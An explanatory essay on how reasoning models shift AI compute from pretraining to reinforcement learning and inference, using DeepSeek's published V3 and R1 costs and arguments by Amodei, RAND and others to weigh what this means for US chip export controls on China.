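# Reasoning models and the shift of AI compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

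## What pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference are, and what export controls restrict

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running the model on specialised chips for weeks or months. From about 2020 to 2024, the standard way to get a better model was to train with more parameters, text and chips. Since late 2024, much of the progress has also come from a later stage of training, in which the model practises on tasks, and from longer computation when the model answers. This shift matters for trade policy as well as engineering, because since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in the belief that frontier models (the most capable of their day) require large numbers of them.

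"Compute" means the computing work used to train or run a model, or the chips that do it. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Toby Ord, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025).

### One model's life

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published an unusually open account of its training, so R1 is a convenient example. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model, V3. To make a model like V3, engineers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly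 to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. This process is called pretraining, and the resulting model is called the base model.

No single chip could do this in a reasonable time, so thousands share the work. They have to keep exchanging partial results, so they need very fast links to one another. Chips linked this way to train one model form a training cluster. Ord cites an estimate that the compute used in language-model pretraining grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. He thinks growth has since slowed, though by how much is unclear.

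A base model has learned a lot, but it solves problems unreliably. If asked "How many three-digit numbers divide evenly by 7?", it may give a plausible but wrong number, or it may write more quiz questions, because such text often continues that way.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes this. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, has it write many attempts, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make text like that in the successful attempts more likely. For the question above, only attempts that end in 128 earn a reward. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for right answers, not for the steps in between. Long chains of reasoning emerged anyway, and longer chains predictably gave better results. A reasoning model is one that has learned, mainly through RL, to write out a long chain of thought before it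 answers.

Developers already used RL to make chat models more helpful, with people or other models rating the replies, but its success on broad reasoning tasks in language was new. RL works best where attempts can be checked quickly and in large numbers. Software can verify thousands of mathematical proofs in parallel, whereas a robot arm may need several minutes for a single try at loading a dishwasher. Epoch AI therefore expected AI progress in mathematics and programming to run well ahead of progress in most paid work.

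Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model generates one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to get the next. The computation needed therefore rises with the length of the output, and a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much as an answer of 20. For the question above, the reasoning model might find the first and last multiples, 105 and 994, divide both by 7 to get 15 and 142, count 128 numbers from 15 to 142, and check the count before giving its answer, which may be all the user sees.

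Test-time scaling means raising performance by using more inference on each task, either through longer chains of thought or by making several attempts and picking one. This helped earlier models little. Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4 ran into sharply diminishing returns when users told it to think for longer. With RL training, models gain enough from the additional tokens to justify their cost.

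Correct chains of thought can also be used to train other models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Epoch AI suspects that something similar explains why the version of xAI's Grok-3 that does not reason at length did well on a hard mathematics exam. Distillation makes it harder to calculate what a model cost, because someone else may have paid for part of the compute behind it.

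### Four uses for a developer's chips

A developer uses its chips for pretraining, RL, research experiments and serving. Pretraining happens once for each base model, and the compute it needs doesn't depend on how many people use the result. RL is also one-off in this sense, although a developer can put the same base model through further rounds and release the result as a new version. Research experiments are trial runs, most of them far smaller than the final one, that help staff decide what to build next. The compute they need doesn't depend on the number of users either, but the experiments are ongoing and their compute use grows with the number of ideas a laboratory wants to test. Serving is inference for users and customers at volume, and its compute use grows with the number of questions they ask.

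Serving compute grows with the number of questions, and test-time scaling also makes it grow with the work done on each one. Ord calculates that if a developer uses 100 times as much inference compute per answer, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model and so handle about 1% as many tasks.

The word "inference" is confusing here because it covers both one-off costs and running costs. Every attempt a model makes during RL is inference, but it counts as a development cost. Ord distinguishes inference during training from inference at deployment, and thinks the policy implications of the new methods depend mostly on the balance between the two. If the growth comes at deployment, AI companies become less like software firms, which spend heavily to develop a product and very little to serve each additional customer. Power-hungry single-site data centres also become less necessary,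 because separate requests don't have to run in one place as a big pretraining run does. The effects of growth in inference during training are less clear, and might even include a revival of pretraining scaling.

When reasoning models were new, Epoch AI guessed that developers would keep spending roughly comparable amounts on internal training and on serving outside users, with no lasting tilt toward either. Developers have long been able to trade one kind of compute for the other. For instance, they can train a smaller model on more data until it matches a larger model trained on less, then serve the smaller one more cheaply. Epoch AI based its guess on an analogy with past trades of this sort, which favoured comparable spending on the two. It called the guess speculative and the data very limited. The comparison leaves out research experiments, which it treats as a separate item.

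### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It required a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and the bureau told exporters to expect refusal in most cases. The requirement covered Nvidia's H100, then the company's best AI chip, and also applied to chips that foreign firms make with certain American software or technology. The rule also required licences for goods bound for any "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.) Other provisions covered the machinery for making advanced chips. The bureau gave mostly military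 reasons for the controls, citing weapons design, battlefield planning and surveillance, and AI as one means of improving them.

A year later the bureau closed gaps in its rules, and by then the training of frontier models was one of its main concerns. The 2022 test had caught only chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which had slower links but much the same computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explained that the new test ignored the links. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A data-centre chip needed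 a licence at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at 1,600 or more if its performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, reached 5.92. The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. Sellers of data-centre chips in a band just below these thresholds had to notify the bureau, which gave itself 25 days to object. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. It did not decide how to treat remote access, the renting of chips in another company's data centre, often in another country, but said it was concerned and asked for comments. The US government has since changed the limits, in 2025 and 2026.

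According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, a core premise of the controls is that a frontier model needs a large cluster of the best chips, so a country without them falls behind. The trade newsletter WTTL reports in *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules* that Kendler, then the Commerce official in charge of export administration, spoke of two aims, to keep China from dangerous capabilities that future models might have and to preserve a relative American advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* gives a looser reading, that the point was to limit China's total training resources more than to stop any one project.

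One strong Chinese model is a serious problem for the reading that a frontier model strictly requires a huge cluster. If the controls instead work by limiting China's total compute, China could still produce a few such models, but it would produce fewer of them, less often. The Foundation for American Innovation set out this looser reading after a strong Chinese model had already appeared. But the bureau's text gives it some support, since in 2023 the bureau objected to China's "development and deployment" of advanced models, and the TPP thresholds apply regardless of how the buyer uses the chip.

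### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and published a chart in which its score on a hard mathematics test rose with both more RL and more inference on each question. DeepSeek released V3 in late December and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed comparably to o1, and DeepSeek offered it at about 4% of o1's price. R1 was also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters and anyone with enough chips could run it. A week before R1's release, the outgoing Biden administration had issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and capped sales to most countries. After the release, technology shares fell steeply and a dispute over the controls began.

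DeepSeek had reported training V3 for $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that if such figures held up, scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers into innovations that their better-supplied American rivals were not making, and the controls had partly defeated their own purpose. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in the controls, including legal sales of chips that matched the performance of those available in the US, smuggling, lax oversight of chip manufacturers, and updates so slow that Chinese firms had time to stockpile. Rhodium Group's analysts added that efficiency and scale have always gone together, and that developers with more chips would use DeepSeek's methods to build bigger models. They also pointed out that DeepSeek itself named restricted access to chips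 as a significant obstacle, which weakens the claim that R1 proved chips no longer mattered. In early 2025, both sides were relying largely on one company's success as evidence.

People often confuse two questions. One is whether the capability of frontier models still depends on large training clusters. The other is whether export controls restrict compute for RL, experiments or serving, if that is where developers now need it. Even if a shortage of compute would hold China back, it could still obtain what it needs through remote access or through chips like Nvidia's H20, which was designed to stay within the American limits. This is why ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* bases its case on inference capacity and its growing part in AI progress.

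There are three competing views on how much compute limits AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) represents the view that progress depends less and less on computing power, and that Chinese laboratories are working around the chip shortage. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, holds that compute still limits how capable models can be, because larger models, more experiments and more powerful deployed systems all take vast amounts of it. The third view is that compute now limits how widely a country can use AI more than how good its best models are. The historian Chris Miller comes close to this view in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, where he finds that the chip controls have not kept Chinese laboratories from making highly competitive models but may make it harder for China to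 deploy them at scale.

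## The view that frontier capability no longer needs large training clusters

Proponents of this view argue that a developer with a good base model can turn it into a reasoning model with a small amount of RL. The RL needs only a modest number of chips, and they don't all have to be in one place. Anyone with a hard task can then pay for the model to think longer instead of waiting for someone to train a bigger one. Proponents conclude that a government that keeps a rival from getting large training clusters does little to limit the rival's AI capabilities.

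In July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which criticized rules that single out models by the FLOP used to train them. The EU had set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order had set one at 10^26. Hooker called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that many improvements to a model, such as cleaner data, a search tool, a chain of thought, or writing many answers and keeping the best, add little or nothing to its training FLOP. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

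BLOOM is an older model, so that comparison shows that methods improved, not that size stopped helping. Hooker granted that adding scale is the least risky way to get gains and expected the biggest systems to keep growing in the short term. Her argument applies only partly to export controls. A compute threshold has to sort individual models correctly, so one capable model trained with little compute is enough to undermine it. Chip controls only have to make compute scarcer for a whole country, and they can still do some good if part of the progress doesn't require more compute.

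She goes further in a later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, which Dubach (2026) summarises in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. She argues that scaling laws (formulas relating a model's quality to its size, data and compute) reliably forecast how well a model predicts text but not how well it does useful tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats her case against thresholds and adds that fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with further examples) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

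Critics of the chip controls often reach this conclusion by a different argument. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes almost no use of RL. It argues that a blockade made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people at all mental work, was a few years away and only the best American chips could reach it. But it holds that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that Chinese firms build capable models anyway, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which relied entirely on domestic chips. On this account, the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The claim about scaling is the weak part of the argument, because frontier models have improved a great deal since the commentary appeared in February 2026. The point about GLM-5 doesn't depend on that claim, but assessing it requires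 a closer look at what Chinese developers have managed, which comes later.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that DeepSeek's V3 shows export controls "cannot completely prevent" a country from building models near the frontier. That is hard to dispute, but the controls could still have a considerable effect. The stronger claim, that they have little effect, rests mostly on R1.

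### What DeepSeek spent on V3 and R1

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks of parameters. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chips with slower links. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, so the run took about 55 days.

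DeepSeek made R1 from V3 in two steps. It first applied RL directly to the base model, with no worked examples written by people, and called the result R1-Zero. This model reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So DeepSeek assembled a set of readable worked examples, partly by cleaning up R1-Zero's output, and trained the base model again with those examples and more RL to produce R1.

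*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cost of each part, and the table below compares these costs with V3's. DeepSeek estimated the dollar amounts by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, instead of reporting what it spent.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
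| V3: later training, including some RL | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training the final model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips, though some secondary reports say 648. DeepSeek writes the number as "64*8", which is easy to misread. It also says the R1-Zero run took about 198 hours, which on 512 chips gives the 101,000 chip-hours in the table. On 648 chips, the total would have been 128,000. The final model took about another 80 hours on the same chips. Altogether, turning V3 into R1 took less than 12 days on a quarter as many chips as V3's pretraining, and used about 5.5% as many chip-hours.

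That 5.5% produced large gains. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 77.9%. RL helped most where a program could check the answer, and R1's advantage over V3 shrank or vanished elsewhere. R1 scored 65.9 on a set of programming problems, where V3 had scored 36.2, and 71.5 against 59.1 on graduate-level science questions, but it did slightly worse than V3 on a test of following instructions.

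Using more compute on each problem raised the score further. When Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer each competition problem repeatedly and took the most common answer, its score rose to 86.7%. At R1's launch price of $2.20 per million output tokens, sixteen attempts at a problem, each at the longest length DeepSeek allowed in its tests, would cost about $1.15. This is what proponents mean when they say that a user can buy capability one question at a time. It is a much better bargain for a single competition problem than for a service with millions of users, and how far longer thinking can replace a better model is a separate question.

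The figures also support Hooker's complaint about thresholds. Epoch AI calculated that V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold, and adding even a generous estimate of the RL compute doesn't bring the total near it. Yet o1 outscored R1 on only six of the eleven benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' results.

DeepSeek's published costs, which many people suspected were understated, stand up well to outside checks. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concluded that V3 follows the known scaling laws. An Epoch AI analyst found the reported chip-hours, if anything, high for such a model, since the chips did useful arithmetic at only about 23% of their top speed. Before DeepSeek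 published the cost of R1's RL, the same analyst estimated it at around $1 million, about three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. His estimate depended on how many attempts the model made at each step, which he had to guess from an earlier DeepSeek paper and flagged as his largest uncertainty.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

R1 is evidence that RL can be cheap, but not that it can be spread over distant sites, because DeepSeek apparently used a single block of 512 chips. The case for spreading RL across sites depends on how pretraining and RL move data.

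According to Epoch AI's analysis of V3, the chips have to exchange a lot of data in pretraining because the parts of the model that handle a given token mostly sit on different chips. Delivering each token's data to the right parts, once per layer, comes to nearly 7 megabytes per token, or about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. This alone would have taken more than 11 days on the links between DeepSeek's servers, and a full training step involves several such exchanges. Without countermeasures, communication could have taken longer than the 55 days of the run. DeepSeek overlapped the exchanges with arithmetic and arranged the model so that parts often used together were close together, where links are faster. Even so, it needed all the chips in one place.

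RL involves both updating the model's parameters and generating attempts at problems. Updating the parameters resembles pretraining and needs fast links between chips. Generating attempts is inference, and each copy of the model can do it independently. The chips that hold one copy need good links to each other, but they only have to send back text and scores, which take a few bytes per token instead of megabytes.

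Traffic in the other direction is heavier, because each copy needs the updated parameters. For a model of V3's size, these take up around 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which takes about nine minutes to send on a 10-gigabit line. The parameters don't have to be sent after every adjustment, which would be impractically slow. In an RL run on a model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 adjustments before generating more. Attempts from a slightly outdated copy of the model are still useful, so distant machines can keep working while new parameters are on their way.

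In Epoch AI's formula for R1, generating attempts and learning from them take about equal amounts of arithmetic. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when learning, so generation, which a developer could move elsewhere, probably takes more than half of the chip time. The learning step still needs a training cluster, though a smaller one than pretraining would.

In spring 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using contributors' machines around the world to generate attempts at problems and a central group of chips to do the learning. Training began from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained, and Prime Intellect reported that the result was only slightly better. The run showed that the method can train a model of that size without making it worse. Because it started from a strong reasoning model,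 it doesn't show whether scattered machines could have produced large gains like those R1-Zero made from a raw base model.

The argument applies particularly to China. To the extent that its AI chips are spread across many mid-sized data centres rather than a few very large ones, pretraining leaves much of that capacity idle or poorly used. A site too small to pretrain a frontier model can still generate and score attempts for RL, or answer users' questions, and sites with different makes of chip can share the work because they exchange only text. If China's capacity is fragmented in this way, it becomes more valuable as developers move from pretraining to RL, and a count of the country's largest clusters understates its position. Hooker adds that training spread over hardware with many owners may be infeasible to trace, which would make it hard to police.

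This argument seems right but incomplete, because the number of chips still limits how much computing a scattered fleet can do. Chips can't serve customers while they are running RL attempts, and older chips do less work per hour. The argument weakens the case for controls on large clusters, but it does much less to weaken the case for controls on the total supply of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation interprets the policy as aiming at total supply.

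### What the published cost leaves out

The most common reply, which is correct, is that $294,000 is the price of the last step only. The most important cost it omits is the base model. If an RL run rewards only right answers, a model that fails every attempt learns nothing. V3's base model started at 15.6% on the mathematics competition, so roughly one attempt in six succeeded and it had plenty to learn from. A weak base model might succeed once in a thousand attempts and learn very slowly. Epoch AI's analyst concludes that a good, cheap and fast base model "is most of the difficulty". Guo and colleagues similarly write that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which RL unlocks given hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and "sufficient computational resources".

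Adding the cost of training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that this is still small. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took eleven times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on H100s, a better chip than V3 used. Someone has to pretrain a base model, but DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so other developers can start from them and pay only for the RL.

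The cost of experiments is harder to estimate. DeepSeek says V3's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. R1's figure excludes trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which the company ran on older A100 chips before committing to the full-sized one. The final V3 run never had to go back to an earlier saved version, so any failures came before it, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows what they cost.

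*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the theory of RL is less mature than that of pretraining, so its developers had to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model. To choose a learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) for the supervised stage before RL, they ran four versions in parallel on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That one choice, for a model with 32 billion parameters, used about 37,000 chip-hours, a quarter of R1's whole reported budget. The experiments behind R1 probably used at least as much compute as R1's reported budget.

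Then there are the chips themselves. Gregory Allen, in *DeepSeek* (2025), testimony to a US House committee by the head of an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepts that a model like V3 can come from H800s alone. He calls the further claim, that high-performance AI doesn't take huge numbers of advanced chips, wrong. He cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and the figure covers everything the two firms did with the machines, so it is no more the price of R1 than $294,000 is. But if it is even roughly right, V3's pretraining used about 4% of the fleet, and the rest was available for the experiments that made V3 and R1 possible. (Allen also says that V3's figure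 leaves out all training after pretraining. It does include 5,000 hours of that, as the table above shows.)

The published figures all exclude salaries. That matters to investors, but export controls don't restrict the hiring of engineers, so the omitted chip-hours matter more for judging the controls.

Despite these omissions, the view holds up fairly well as a claim about the cost of catching up. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's o1 that RL on chains of thought worked and roughly what it could achieve. Allen judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer, and Epoch AI's analyst put the company about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. A follower that far behind can skip many of the experiments the leader had to run, and a few thousand second-tier chips may be enough for its final runs.

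R1 is much weaker evidence about the cost of being first. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. R1's low cost also dates from a time when RL for reasoning was new and a small amount of it produced large gains. If developers now have to spend far more on RL for each further gain, the 5.5% figure reflects only the early cost.

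## The view that compute still limits how capable models can be

People who think compute still limits capability accept that R1 was cheap, but they argue that cheap methods don't help a developer with few chips catch up to one with many, because the one with more chips can use the same methods at a larger scale. Dario Amodei made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after R1 came out. He runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

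Amodei thinks AI developers put each saving from better methods into training a more capable model, because such a model is worth so much to them. Their spending therefore stays the same or grows. He thinks people instead picture AI as one product of constant quality, which takes fewer chips to make as methods improve.

### One saving shared by two developers

Amodei illustrates this with made-up round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A better method lowers the cost of reaching any given score. If it doubles what each dollar buys, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million or 60% for $50 million. Amodei says that frontier companies often find efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x.

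Suppose two developers, one with $10 million to spend on training and the other with $100 million, both learn the same new method. If the method multiplies the value of each dollar by *m*, a developer spending *C* million dollars scores 20 + 20 × log₁₀(*m* × *C*).

| | Follower ($10 million) | Leader ($100 million) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Method twice as efficient | 46% | 66% | 20 points |
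| Method ten times as efficient | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The follower gets a much better model but is no closer to the leader. The gap depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, because *m* raises both scores equally.

The gap lasts only if more compute keeps bringing similar gains. Suppose that beyond 60% each tenfold increase added only 5 points instead of 20. A tenfold saving would then take the follower to 60% and the leader to 65%, shrinking the lead from 20 points to 5. The leader also needs access to the method that saves compute. If the follower kept a tenfold saving to itself, it would draw level. DeepSeek published its methods, so its American rivals could copy them, but those rivals keep many of their own methods secret. The leader also has to spend its extra compute on training. A company with ten times the chips and ten times the customers may have no more compute left for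 training.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND made a similar argument the following week. They argued that an efficiency gain lets a developer either re-create an existing capability with less compute, as DeepSeek did with R1, or reach a new one with the same compute, and that companies with hundreds of thousands of top chips can do the second. They also responded to the claim that scarcity makes engineers more inventive, writing that if it did, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This is a fair reply to the idea that a chip shortage is an advantage, but a good laboratory can still survive one.

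Amodei also denied that V3 was an unusual bargain. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. Lin and Heim's figures imply the same rate. Better algorithms have halved the compute needed about every eight months for twelve years, and better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years, which together halve the cost every six months. On that trend, a model from the end of 2024 should cost three or four times less than an equally good one from a year earlier. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the American models from that earlier date. He thought the difference was worth about another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, against $5.6 million for V3. The factor of two is his own estimate, and he gave no exact cost for Sonnet, so the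 calculation shows only that V3's price was unsurprising.

### Why reinforcement learning was cheap in 2025

Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3. In his view, RL on chains of thought was so new that everyone was spending very little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's reported cost of $294,000 falls within that range.

The next three tenfold increases in spending add $9 million, $90 million and $900 million. A company with a modest budget can afford the first increases about as easily as a much larger one, so for a while the two produce similar models if both start from a strong base model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass rapidly as companies raised their spending on RL to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Chinese laboratories have continued to release competitive reasoning models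 since then, so the forecast was wrong if it meant that only a few rich companies could make good ones. It may still be right about the very best models, depending on how much further RL improves models as spending rises, which researchers have since measured.

Amodei based his case for export controls on the size of the later steps. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips, some of them probably smuggled, didn't show that the controls had failed, because the controls weren't designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden but $100 billion can't.

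### Inference as an input to building models

In the worked example, compute means the money spent on training runs. Developers now also use a lot of inference to build models, so a shortage of chips that are good at running models can limit both development and service to customers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this point in 2025 about Nvidia's H20 chip. Developers run existing models to write training text, called synthetic data, and to generate the attempts scored in RL. Lin and Heim add that serving customers can feed back into training, because it yields more synthetic data and more practice. They compare this to AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. In each case, a developer that can run its models more gets more material for training the next one.

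The chips that suit this work aren't always those that suit pretraining. According to Lin and Heim, the H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, yet IFP calculates that the H20 is 20% faster at inference. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each token it writes, so its speed depends heavily on how quickly its memory delivers them, and the H20's memory is fast. Both groups therefore wanted Washington to block sales of the H20 to China, even though it is a poor chip for a large pretraining run.

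For most of AI's history, people designed the research experiments and used chips only to run them. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by writing code and using software, now do part of the design work, and every step they take requires inference.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Aditya Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company also said that an automatic check had screened more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures describe the same agents, each took an action about every 80 seconds, day and night. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it can complete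 most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

All of this is self-reported. Anthropic calculated the 26% from its internal records, and the number of agents doesn't show how many chips they use, since an agent waiting for a program to finish uses almost none. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Still, these agents use a substantial amount of inference, which brings in no revenue directly and which a developer short of chips would have to cut.

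It is harder to estimate how much extra compute speeds up research. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The exponents are a modelling choice rather than measured values. Labour can be human or AI, and compute means the chips that run experiments. Progress needs both, because researchers come up with ideas and use chips to test them. Under this formula, a developer with ten times the compute and the same staff progresses about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If agents did all the labour, and the developer also ran ten times as many of them, it would progress ten times as fast. People still do much of the work, so under the formula the advantage falls somewhere between these two figures.

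In the worked example, the leader gains only because it applies shared methods at larger scale. If more compute also produces more methods, and the leader keeps them private, the gap grows.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether any of this is happening. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to help from AI.

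METR's finding counts against the simplest version of this view, in which models improve because training runs get bigger. Growth in training compute may still have produced progress at the old rate, but something else produced the speed-up. Tadepalli replies that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Counting that increase cuts AI's own share of the speed-up from 80% to under half. He infers the increase from the incentive, and outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On either account, the extra progress used chips to run agents or experiments, so METR's finding weakens the case that training clusters are the limit more than the case that total compute is.

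METR also saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would significantly slow Anthropic within the next 12 months, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic is one of the best-supplied developers in the world, so this doesn't show that compute no longer limits anyone, or how fast Anthropic would progress with a tenth of the chips. METR added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it may have missed some bottlenecks.

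### If returns flatten, or the follower needs only a fixed level

This view depends on returns to compute that keep rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. This is good evidence against the claim that progress has stalled, but weaker evidence about returns to compute, because progress can speed up while each added chip contributes less, if developers buy chips fast enough.

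Anthropic has considered that the trend might stall, either because its curves are S-shaped or because chips or energy run short. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. But an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it bends. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the jump in ability with Mythos, a model Anthropic released in 2026, might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. If this is right, capability still follows compute closely, and progress will slow once the chips or the money for such increases run out.

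The argument has a second weakness, which follows from Amodei's own numbers. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 20 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can then match the leader's current capability without spending more. Lin and Heim give an extreme example, in which training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

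Chip controls can lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up, because part of the fall in cost comes from better hardware. A follower that can't buy newer chips has to rely on better algorithms alone. At Lin and Heim's rate of one halving every eight months, a tenfold saving then takes about 27 months instead of 20. In early 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 level with American models 7 to 10 months older, and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips. If cost falls fourfold each year, that difference in chips would produce a lag of 6 to 9.5 months, close to his estimate. Both of his figures are rough guesses, so the match is only mild support for this calculation. He also expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. That implies a longer lag, which can be tested against the later record of Chinese models.

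How much the argument supports the controls therefore depends on which of Kendler's two aims for them matters more. If returns keep rising, a lead in compute preserves a relative American advantage for as long as the lead lasts, but it can only delay dangerous capabilities in China. A country doesn't need the best model in the world to get help designing a particular weapon, and once it has a model that is good enough, it keeps that model even if the leader's models improve.

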